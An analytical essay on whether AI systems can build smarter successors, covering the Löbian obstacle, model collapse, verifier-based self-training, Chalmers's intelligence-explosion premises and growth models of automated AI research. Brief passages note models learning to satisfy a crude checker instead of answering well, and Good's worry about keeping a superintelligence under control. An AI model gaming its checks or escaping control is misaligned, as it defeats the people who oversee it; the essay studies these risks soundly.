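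### Why a machine cannot prove its successor trustworthy

In 1955, the logician Martin Löb proved a limit on what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Let T be a system that includes basic arithmetic, and let P be any statement. Löb's theorem says that if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P. So T can establish the reliability of its own proofs of P only if it can already prove P.

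The proof uses a sentence L that means "If T proves L, then P." Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves that T proves L, and from these two facts it proves P. This reasoning can be carried out within T, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves P." By assumption, T also proves "if T proves P, then P." Together, these imply "if T proves L, then P", which is L. T therefore proves L, and by the reasoning above it also proves P.

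If P is the false statement "0 = 1", the claim that P is true if T proves it amounts to the claim that T never proves P. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved this claim about itself would also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

This creates a problem for an AI system that acts only when it has proved in T that the action is safe. Suppose the system could build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It cannot check all the successor's decisions beforehand, because the successor is meant to make decisions that its maker could not reach in time. It could justify building the successor by proving that the successor will do only what T proves to be safe, and that whatever T proves to be safe is safe. But T cannot prove the second part as a general rule.

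Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. The system could give its successor a weaker logic that T can prove reliable. But that successor would have to give its own successor a still weaker logic, and after enough generations the machines could prove very little. This result is the closest in this section to the creator limit, because a maker that requires a general proof of reliability can approve only a successor with a weaker logic than its own.

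The obstacle limits what a maker can prove about its successor, but a successor can be better without a proof that it is. DeepMind's engineers showed that AlphaZero could beat Stockfish by having the two programs play each other, not by proving it in advance. Evolution produced human minds without any proof. A maker can also prove many particular facts about a successor, for example that one of its components always sorts a list correctly.

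Tests give weaker assurance than proofs. If a successor passes all 1,000 randomly chosen tests, its maker can be about 95% confident that it will fail on fewer than 3 in 1,000 cases of the same kind. The tests provide much less evidence about unfamiliar situations, and they cannot guarantee that a long series of successors will all keep the same goals. The Löbian obstacle is therefore a serious concern for anyone who wants certainty about safety, but it does not stop machines from becoming more intelligent.

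### Training on one's own output

A more recent argument against self-improvement concerns language models that learn from text written by earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in 2024. In a 2023 version of the work, they trained a small language model, OPT-125M, on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on the output of the one before.

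The models got worse but did not become useless. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) report in *Position*, a critical review of this research, that the models' errors in predicting real text rose at first, then fell somewhat and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later generations wrote more of the kind of text to which the original model gave a high probability, but they also wrote some that it would never have produced.

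*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists three causes of such decline. A model may be unable to represent the data accurately, its training may fail to find the best fit, and a finite sample may leave things out. For example, if a word makes up one in a thousand words of a model's output, a sample of 1,000 words has a 37% chance of missing it. A new model that learns only from that sample may never use the word, and then no later generation can learn it. This is why rare words, unusual opinions and obscure facts disappear first.

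Researchers disagree about how serious model collapse is, partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, an image generator's error score doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The experimenters called this collapse because the images had got worse, but others disagreed because the error had stopped growing.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object that many experiments discard all existing data after each round and train the next model only on the previous model's output. Developers have no reason to do this. When they keep the old data and add the new, the evidence suggests that errors level off. Schaeffer and colleagues still consider the loss of rare material a real threat.

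### Fresh data and outside checks

Hector Zenil of King's College London has argued that closed self-training must degenerate. He circulated the argument in January 2026 and later revised it as *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026). Let P be the true distribution of the data, Qₜ the model after *t* rounds of training, and α the share of fresh data in each round. If the model fits its training data perfectly, then

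Qₜ₊₁ = αP + (1 − α)Qₜ.

After *t* rounds, the original model's share of the mixture is (1 − α)ᵗ. With 10% fresh data, it falls to about 12% after 20 rounds and 0.5% after 50, so the model approaches the truth. With no fresh data, a perfect learner stays the same, but a real learner works from finite samples, so it loses variety in each round and cannot recover it. Zenil adds that a model in a closed loop can never gain information about P, because of the data-processing inequality.

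Zenil extends the conclusion to loops in which the share of fresh data shrinks towards zero. This assumes that each round's generated data comes only from the latest model. If a developer instead keeps a million human documents and adds a million generated ones in every round, the human share also shrinks towards zero, but the collection still contains the human documents and the output of all the earlier, less degraded models. Zenil's equation does not describe this case, in which Schaeffer and colleagues report that errors level off.

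A model can also avoid collapse without seeing any human data directly. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. Whether a model collapses depends on whether unstable sources can influence it, directly or through other models. One model in the analysis learns only from another model's output and does not collapse, because that model learns only from stable sources.

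Popular accounts often leave out such conditions. Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* (2026) presented Zenil's work as showing that self-training is "a fool's errand". Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* replies that the theorem is about a system nobody is building, and quotes Zenil as saying that his results "do not prove that all forms of recursive self-improvement collapse". He exempts systems that have fixed rules or an independent check on their answers, such as AlphaZero. The revised version adds that some leading developers now combine statistical learning with symbolic methods, citing Fable and Astra as examples. It calls such systems better, though still limited, candidates for higher forms of induction.

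Zenil still doubts that checks will help much outside formal subjects. He says AlphaZero's success depended on a perfect check, and that none exists for language, general reasoning or the physical world. If another model does the checking, it may degenerate in the same way. If the check is a crude rule, the model being checked will learn to satisfy the rule instead of giving good answers.

A check can be useful without being perfect. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a checker accepts 80% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. For every 100 answers, the checker accepts 48 correct ones and 12 wrong ones, so 80% of the accepted answers are correct. A model that learns from the accepted answers has better training data than its own unfiltered output. The danger is in mistakes that the checker always accepts, because filtering makes them a larger share of the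 training data.

Models are not always good at checking their own work. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from model collapse, and reports that when a model repeatedly revises its own text, improvement usually stops after a few rounds. Part of the evidence dates from 2023, when models were much weaker. Some newer methods are called "verifier-free" because the model judges its own reasoning. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, a 2026 conference presentation, explains that these methods reward reasoning that makes a known correct answer more likely, so someone still has to supply that answer.

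The same presentation divides self-training into setting problems, solving them and checking the solutions. A weak checker can train a strong solver when solutions are easy to check, but the solver then becomes good only at problems of that kind. For broader improvement to continue, a better solver must also lead to better problems and checks.

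## The intelligence-explosion argument, premise by premise

No theorem about programs or proofs rules out a machine smarter than its makers, but that does not make an intelligence explosion likely. The case for one starts with an argument by Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

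Good does not say what the new machines would be better than, but Chalmers does. He argues that a machine better than people at design can design something more intelligent than the best machine people can design. If people designed the first machine, it can therefore design something more intelligent than itself, and its successor can do the same.

This step assumes that the machine can outdo the whole community that built it, but Good compares it only with "any man however clever". Advocates can answer that people would run many copies of the machine.

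The argument has a larger gap, which remains even if every machine builds a better one, because the gains may shrink. If the first machine is 1 point more intelligent than the best human designers, and each generation gains half as much as the one before, the machines lead those designers by 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, and the *n*th machine leads by 2 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. Every machine beats its designer, but the lead over people never reaches 2 points, so if leaving people "far behind" takes a lead of 100, no machine ever does it.

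Shrinking gains do not always lead to a ceiling. If the gains are 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total eventually passes any number, although it takes about 10⁴³ machines to pass 100. Good's inference shows at most that each gain is greater than zero, but an explosion depends on how large the gains are.

Good also called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make. The film-maker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote this remark usually leave out its condition, which is that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The condition affects whether people would benefit from the explosion, not whether it happens, since a machine that nobody controls could still design better ones. In 1959, in a passage that Stafforini quotes, Good had already written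 that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race.

Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. His assistant told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. In notes from 1998, Good wrote that he suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers split Good's reasoning into separate premises so that critics would have to say which one they rejected:

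1. There will be human-level AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is human-level AI, AI beyond human level will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI beyond human level, superintelligence will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore there will be superintelligence before too long, absent defeaters.

He calls the premises the equivalence premise, the extension premise and the amplification premise. "Human-level" means at least as intelligent as an average person, so the extension premise covers the range from average ability to that of the most intelligent human.

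Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. If machines reached human level in 2250 and superintelligence in 2310, his conclusion would have been right. So even if the argument is sound, it doesn't support the forecast that the singularity will come within decades.

The economist Robin Hanson thought the conclusion too weak to matter, because human intelligence is growing anyway. Average IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect). In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on the original paper, Chalmers answered that people would gain 90 points in 300 years at that rate, which might take them beyond the present human level but not as far above it as people now are above mice.

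### Copying a brain or repeating evolution

Chalmers's main argument for the equivalence premise relies on brain emulation, which means simulating a brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to natural laws, and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. Because he defines intelligence by behaviour, a successful emulation would count as human-level AI.

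In *Introduction*, a guide to the commentaries, Awret (2012) reports several objections. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield denied that the brain works by computation, and the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky doubted that anyone could simulate microscopic physical processes closely enough. Chalmers relied on his long timescale to answer Plotnitsky. He thought people would probably be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allowed another century for whatever other structure matters to intelligence and a third century for the body and its surroundings, though he admitted that these were rough guesses.

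The engineer Igor Aleksander argued that nobody could design a mind greater than a human one without complete knowledge of the human mind. Chalmers replied that people could copy a brain in detail, then experiment on the copy to learn how it thinks. A maker could therefore reproduce intelligence without understanding it. But a perfect copy of a brain is exactly as intelligent as the original, so copying alone gives no reason to reject the claim that no creator can make something smarter than itself.

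Chalmers's other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that even if intelligent life evolved on only one planet in a trillion, that planet's inhabitants would still look back on a history in which evolution had succeeded. The fact that evolution produced people is therefore weak evidence of how hard the task was. Intelligence that evolved separately in other animals, such as octopuses, is better evidence, because people would exist whether or not octopuses were clever. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that human-level intelligence is probably not exceedingly unlikely to evolve on a planet like Earth, but Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

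Today's language models came from neither route, though Chalmers had also listed machine learning as a possibility, and Good had expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. The models are better evidence for the equivalence premise than either argument, since they do many kinds of intellectual work better than an average person. They also fail at some things that an average person finds easy, so whether they have reached human level depends on how much those failures should count.

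### Whether people can extend the method

A defender of the creator limit has to reject the extension premise. Chalmers supports this premise by observing that computing products soon become obsolete because people find ways to improve them. He calls a method of building AI "extendible" if people can easily improve it and get more intelligent systems. By this definition, if an extendible method produces human-level AI, people can improve the method and build AI that is more intelligent than humans. But Chalmers needs to support the claim that people will reach human level by an extendible method, or by one that soon leads to an extendible method.

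Chalmers thought that machine learning, artificial evolution and direct programming were probably extendible, because people can usually improve an algorithm. People already create human-level intelligence by having children, but that method isn't extendible, since, as Chalmers points out, having better sex doesn't make the children geniuses. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original.

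The AI researcher Drew McDermott rejected all three and objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that the extension premise only requires extending a method from human level to somewhat beyond it, and that later machines could find new methods.

An opponent could still assert the creator limit without Descartes's principle or any other reason, saying that people's ability to create intelligence just happens to stop at exactly the human level. Chalmers admits this possibility but finds it implausible. He is right that it would be a strange coincidence for most methods, though not for a method that works by imitating people.

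Language models begin with such a method. It is clearly extendible in one sense, because developers have gained a great deal by using more text, larger networks and more computing power. But these improvements make the models better at predicting what people write. Like the chess models, a language model may outdo the individuals it learned from, but even a perfect predictor with skills that people lack would still write as people do. Training on human text is therefore like brain emulation, in that making the copy more faithful does not keep making it better than the original.

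Chalmers allowed for this by accepting a non-extendible method if it soon leads to an extendible one. There is a precedent in the game of Go. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky recalls that DeepMind's AlphaGo began with a vast number of human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero started with none, played against itself for three days and became far better than any person.

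Developers of language models have taken a similar step. After training a model on human text, they train it on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and they reward any solution that passes, whether or not a person would have written it. They can extend this method as long as they can find harder problems and reliable checks. The extension premise is therefore plausible for such problems, but much less certain for subjects in which human approval is the only test.

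### The proportionality thesis

The amplification premise repeats Good's inference, but Chalmers requires a minimum gain in intelligence at each step. He uses δ for the gain from the maker to the first machine beyond human level. A later machine counts as the next in the series only if it exceeds its own maker by at least δ. McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller gains approaches a limit, and Chalmers replied that his definition excludes such a series.

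The reply is correct, and the conclusion now follows from the premises, but advocates have to show that each machine can build a successor that is better by the full δ. In the series that starts with people at 0 and continues with machines at 1, 1.5 and 1.75, δ is 1. The machine at 1.5 is only half a point better than the one before it, so it does not count, and the series stops after one machine.

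Chalmers bases this on the proportionality thesis, the claim that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, the best machine it can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best its maker could design. At 10% a generation, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. The thesis only has to hold for one type of machine that people can build, over as many generations as superintelligence requires.

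Chalmers thought this was the most promising place to challenge the argument. Intelligence might have an upper limit not far above the human level. Or it might not correlate closely with design ability, so that a brilliant machine could be a mediocre designer of machines. Returns might also diminish. If the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many steps follow. Thorstad bases much of his criticism of the singularity hypothesis on diminishing returns.

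Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is thin. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. This may show that a small advantage in ability can sometimes produce much better results. But Turing relied on other people's mathematics and engineering, and he never designed anything as intelligent as himself, which is the kind of design the thesis is about.

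Chalmers also argued that greater speed could make up for diminishing returns. He imagined a being that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and wrote that it would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs. This is a good reason to take a speed explosion seriously, but it does not support the proportionality thesis.

In 2012 Chalmers said he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the thesis, because he thought the success of his argument might depend on it. Aleksander did raise the issue. According to Awret, Aleksander argued that greater intelligence might bring diminishing returns in design ability.

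A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley suggested a useful parody of Good's argument. It defines a superteacher as someone whom people have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, although the reasoning has the same form as Good's. Chalmers answers that people may not be able to train a superteacher at all, and that a teacher who is 10% better does not necessarily produce pupils who teach 10% better. The brain also limits what any pupil can learn.

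An advocate can reply that a machine's designer can change its hardware, memory and way of learning, while a teacher has to work with the pupil's brain as it is. This difference makes a machine explosion more likely than a teaching explosion. But Good's inference does not include this fact about machines, so the form of his argument alone does not establish the conclusion.

### What counts as a defeater

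Chalmers qualifies each of his premises with "absent defeaters". The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard him present the argument in New York and attacked it in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Pigliucci complained that the qualification reduces the argument to the claim that something is true unless something proves it false.

Chalmers avoids that criticism by defining a defeater narrowly, as something that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Motivational defeaters are a lack of interest in building the machines, or a decision to prevent others from building them. An inability to build the machines is not a defeater, so if people tried for several centuries, in peace and with plenty of money,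 and still could not build human-level AI, the equivalence premise would be false. Chalmers admits that the boundary is blurred, since a shortage of resources could count either as an obstacle to using an ability or as a reason why people never had it.

He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind. People might ban the research, or advanced machines might decide that building successors was against their interests. When he discussed a ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not impose one, because a foreign power might then develop the technology first.

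Prinz (2013) objects that the argument "proves both too much and too little". The charge that it proves too much draws on Bostrom's simulation argument. If superintelligent beings are likely to arise, they have probably arisen already, and they may run so many simulated worlds that most minds like ours are inside one. Prinz adds that our creators would probably destroy us before we became intelligent enough to threaten them. Chalmers replies that superintelligent beings might run millions of simulations at once and look only at the statistics afterwards. Most simulated people would then be unobserved and harmless, so their creators would have little reason to destroy them.

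Prinz's more serious worry is that disease, war or environmental destruction may end human life long before anyone builds such machines. Chalmers can accept this, because these are situational defeaters. But then his conclusion doesn't show that superintelligence is likely. If there is a 90% chance that some defeater will prevent superintelligence, the chance of it is at most 10%, even if his argument is sound.

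### Whether intelligence has a scale

Thorstad notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that a singularity hypothesis has to specify what quantity is supposed to grow. For the intelligence explosion, this is general intelligence, but critics doubt that general intelligence is a quantity at all.

Pigliucci complained that Chalmers never defined his levels of AI and that nobody knows how to measure intelligence. The measurement problem remains, but the published paper defines the levels by comparison with people and gives arguments for each premise. It also warns against extrapolating from faster hardware, which Pigliucci had accused Chalmers of doing in the talk. Pigliucci has a better case against the extension premise, because the claim that human-level AI will soon become obsolete, as other computing products do, is an extrapolation. His remark that AI researchers had little progress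 to show after decades of work is out of date.

Whether a series of increasingly intelligent machines looks like an explosion depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose that people score ½ and each machine is twice as intelligent as its maker, so that the machines score 1, 2, 4 and 8. This looks like an explosion. Now replace each score *x* with 2 − 1/*x*. People score 0, and the same machines score 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, with no later machine ever reaching 2. Both scales put the machines in the same order, so knowing that each machine is more intelligent than the last isn't enough to determine whether there is an explosion. Chalmers recognized this problem and answered that the scale has to fit people's intuitive sense of what counts as far beyond human. Looking at what the machines can do, such as which problems they solve and how long they take, would be more informative.

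Kelly went further in a 2017 essay, arguing that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless phrase. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, develop a similar view in detail. Like Muehlhauser, they think of general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goal in many environments. But they argue that combining these abilities into one score requires choosing how much each should count, and that different choices are equally reasonable. They also point out that intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless different intelligences can be ordered on a single scale.

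For example, suppose a person scores 60 in mathematics and 90 in practical tasks, while a machine scores 95 and 40. If both count equally, the person averages 75 and the machine 67.5. If mathematics counts three times as much, the person averages 67.5 and the machine 81.25. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to be similarly uneven, with great strengths alongside surprising weaknesses. They conclude that neither a high score on an IQ test nor a silly mistake shows whether a system has broad ability.

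The objection has less force if a machine is better at everything, as Good's definition requires, because it then ranks higher however the abilities are weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a machine is unlikely, because people and machines are built so differently that people will probably keep some advantages.

Kelly's view also creates a problem for the creator limit. If "smarter than humans" is meaningless, so is the claim that humans cannot make anything smarter than themselves. His earlier question about where the extra intelligence will come from assumes that one mind can be greater than another.

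Chalmers gives a version of the argument that doesn't need a general measure of intelligence, and Danaher follows it. It uses two capacities, G and H. G amplifies itself, as programming ability might, and H is something people care about, such as the ability to reason about science. Suppose that people have a G of 100 and can create a machine with a G of 110. If the ability to create G rises at least in proportion to G, that machine can create one with a G of at least 121, which can create one with at least 133.1, and so on. H doesn't have to rise in proportion to G, as long as a large enough increase in G can produce any given level of H.

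This version answers part of Kelly's objection, because an explosion in programming ability doesn't require a ranking of all minds. But it still depends on the proportionality thesis, now applied to G. It also still has the problem of choosing a scale, because the step from 110 to 121 compares ratios. An explosion in programming ability might not improve other abilities much. Chalmers thought the ability to do science was more likely to rise with G than the capacity to be happy, though better designers might at least be able to create happier systems.

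### Intelligence in a body and a culture

The AI researcher François Chollet made a different objection in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Crivello quotes his summary in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet holds that a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He argues that human intelligence is mostly stored in civilisation and that people's surroundings now limit them more than their brains do, so improving the brain alone would not achieve much.

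Chollet also denied that general intelligence exists, citing the "no free lunch" theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky's reply for MIRI uses an old rule for predicting coin tosses. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule sets the probability of another head at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is about two-thirds. The rule soon works well for a coin with any bias. It has no advantage if every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, but in such a world nobody could learn anything from experience. The real world has regularities, and some methods exploit far more of them than others, which is why people can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't, although evolution prepared neither for it.

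Chollet's evidence included children who grew up without human company and never acquired language or other normal human abilities. Yudkowsky replies that nearly all children grow up among people, so evolution had no reason to produce brains that could develop without them. The cases show that human brains need a culture, but not that every possible mind would. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen made a similar objection to Chalmers, who answered that if intelligence needs a body and a culture, people can give an AI system both.

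Language models have made this answer more convincing. If much of human intelligence is stored in civilisation, a good part of it is in writing, and a model can learn from more text in a few months than a person could read in thousands of years. The philosopher Neil Levy, in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, also attributes human success to culture that accumulates over generations, and he concludes that a singularity is either less likely or less threatening than many people think. But reliance on culture is less of an obstacle for machines that can absorb so much of it.

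Chollet's claim about surroundings is harder to answer because it gives reason to doubt the proportionality thesis. If researchers must wait a year for an experiment's results, making them 10% more intelligent will not give them 10% more results that year. Mind Matters (2018) reports that Chollet expects human intelligence to keep increasing as civilisation and AI advance, but at a linear pace.

Chollet also argued that a single human brain cannot design an intelligence greater than itself, since none of the billions of people who have lived has done so. The creator limit may well hold for individuals, but no individual could design and build a modern airliner alone either. Chollet expected civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree more about what such machines could do than about whether people can build them. The machines might contribute to human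 civilisation as people do, held back by the same slow experiments and institutions, or millions of copies might form their own research community and learn from one another much faster than people can.

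## When self-improvement accelerates and when it slows

Machines could keep building better machines forever without causing an intelligence explosion if each improvement took longer to find than the last. As AI software gets better, the easy improvements run out, so the next one takes more research. But better software can also do more research, and progress speeds up only if this second effect is larger. Economists have long used such models to study innovation. The models replace Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which is about intelligence, with a claim about research that people can try to measure.

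### A simple growth model

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI systems took over all research on AI software while the stock of computer chips stayed the same. Let *A* be the level of software, measured by how much useful thinking AI systems can do on those chips. If programmers find a way to run the same system with half the computing power, *A* doubles, because the chips can run twice as many copies. A change that makes each copy better also counts as a doubling if it adds as much useful work.

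In the simplest model, software improves at the rate

dA/dt = k × A^(1 − 1/r) × research effort.

The constant *k* sets the overall pace. The parameter *r*, the returns to research, is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the research makes software four times as good. If *r* is 0.5, research must quadruple to make software twice as good.

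Each doubling of software therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the doubling before. Once AI systems do the research, effort is proportional to *A*, so each doubling of software also doubles the effort available for the next. The next doubling then takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the model gives these results:

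| Returns to research (*r*) | Research for each doubling, compared with the one before | Months for each doubling | Time until software is about 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, … | 40 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12, … | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96, … | about 1,000 years |

When *r* is 2, the intervals between doublings shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to 12 ÷ (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. Such growth, which would reach infinity at a finite date, is called hyperbolic. When *r* is 1, growth is exponential, and the doubling time stays constant. When *r* is 0.5, growth is linear, which is too slow to count as an explosion. Software gains the same amount every year, so after ten years it is 11 times as good as at the start.

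Improvements get harder to find in all three cases. When *r* is 2, the eleventh doubling takes 32 times as much research as the first, but by then the machines can do 1,024 times as much research in a month.

The constant *k* does not affect whether growth speeds up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar result with another model, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. In the simplest version, more productive researchers make progress faster without changing whether that progress feeds on itself. Rapid progress is therefore weak evidence of an explosion. In an example from Eth and Davidson, *r* is 0.7, the first doubling takes a month, and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, yet software becomes about 30 times better in less than a year.

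### What the model leaves out

No real quantity reaches infinity after 41 months. A fixed number of chips can do only so much, however good the software, so *r* must eventually fall to zero. If *r* stayed at 2 for ten doublings and then dropped below 1, the explosion would end with software about 1,000 times better than at the start. Eth and Davidson, like Chalmers, see no reason for the limit to lie just above the human level.

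Researchers also duplicate one another's work. Suppose *r* is 2, but doubling the number of researchers adds only 60% to the amount of useful research. Each doubling of software then takes 88% as long as the last, and the model reaches infinity after about 103 months instead of 41. If doubling the researchers adds only 40%, each doubling of software takes slightly longer than the last, and there is no explosion.

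Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) raise a related problem in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article for Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. They point out that the model puts no limit on how many people can usefully work at once, so with infinitely many researchers it predicts infinite progress in five minutes. But real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

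They also object that most such models increase the number of AI systems, while people mainly want to know what happens if the systems become more intelligent. Infinitely many copies of a system as weak as GPT-2 would change very little. Nobody knows whether a researcher who is twice as clever, which is itself hard to define, would be worth two ordinary researchers or two hundred. If greater intelligence helps research a great deal, the model understates the feedback. If intelligence grows much more slowly than efficiency, the model overstates it.

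### Thorstad's objections and the replies

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he attacks the assumption that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate for a long time. To show how strong this assumption is, he points out that something growing by 2% a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while something that doubles every two years takes twenty. Most advocates of an intelligence explosion expect even faster growth than that. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, which its advocates have to supply.

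Past acceleration is not enough to show that self-improvement will keep accelerating, because rapid growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model published in 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the total would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

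A commenter on *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, replies that the economy's growth rate has risen over the very long run, so continued acceleration would not be extraordinary. But the same history can also be read as a few shifts, each from one steady growth rate to a higher one, and a curve that fits the past can predict the future badly, as the population model did.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find as more of them are found. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by the end each doubling took eighteen times as much research as at the start. Machines would face the same difficulty, and Thorstad concludes that even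 slightly diminishing returns would greatly slow progress after many rounds of self-improvement.

Diminishing returns slow research, but the growth model shows that progress can still accelerate. In Thorstad's own example, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times in 43 years, while research effort had to rise eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. Output therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of research, so *r* was about 5. Eth and Davidson report similar estimates for computing hardware, from 5 to 7, though they warn that these may be too high. If chips had been able to do all the research on chips, and nobody had needed to build factories, the model would have predicted acceleration despite the field's well-known diminishing returns.

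Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made the same point about the whole economy in a 2023 review of the arguments for explosive growth. In standard economic models, ideas keep getting harder to find. Growth can still become hyperbolic if AI systems can do most human work and businesses can spend their extra income on more AI systems. The added AI systems then produce more output and ideas, which pay for still more AI systems. The human workforce doesn't grow this way, because people in rich countries do not use their extra income to raise more children.

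This argument does not prove that superintelligence would follow, because a larger economy is not the same as a more intelligent machine. The commenter on Thorstad's paper thinks the difference matters little in practice. If machines did thousands of times as much intellectual work as people, the world would change enormously even if no single machine were thousands of times more intelligent than a person.

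Bottlenecks and physical constraints are harder to dismiss. Anything that machines cannot speed up will hold back the rest. Thorstad's examples are mining, power supplies and chip factories. The narrowest parts of the best transistors are only about ten atoms across, so engineers cannot shrink them much further. These constraints mainly affect hardware. An explosion in software alone would avoid them for a time, but it would be limited to the chips that already existed.

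Thorstad's remaining reason is that ability grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

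But this evidence partly depends on the choice of scale. In chess ratings, a 400-point lead means about ten times better odds, whatever the players' level. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against the original program multiply by ten each decade. The growth model avoids this problem by measuring software by the useful work it does, but we can learn little about intelligence from that measure.

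### The defences by Chalmers, Bostrom and Yudkowsky

Thorstad finds Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments for sustained growth too weak to overcome these doubts. He replies that Chalmers's example of Turing is one observation from the beginning of computing, before any of the easy discoveries had been made, so it isn't evidence about whether large gains would continue after many generations of improvement. Some of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so the example may be about talent for design rather than intelligence.

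The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more detailed defence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He calculated the rate at which a system's intelligence grows by dividing the quality-weighted effort put into improving it by its "recalcitrance", the amount of such effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. In one of his scenarios, effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence, while recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to it. Intelligence then increases a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

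In the simple growth model, Bostrom's scenario is the case where *r* is infinite. Ideas never become harder to find, so each doubling takes the same amount of research as the last but half the time. Bostrom inferred the falling recalcitrance from past progress in hardware and software, which he took to mean that machine intelligence had been doubling every 18 months. As *Summary* explains, Thorstad thinks the record suggests rising recalcitrance, because each gain in performance has taken more computing power than the last.

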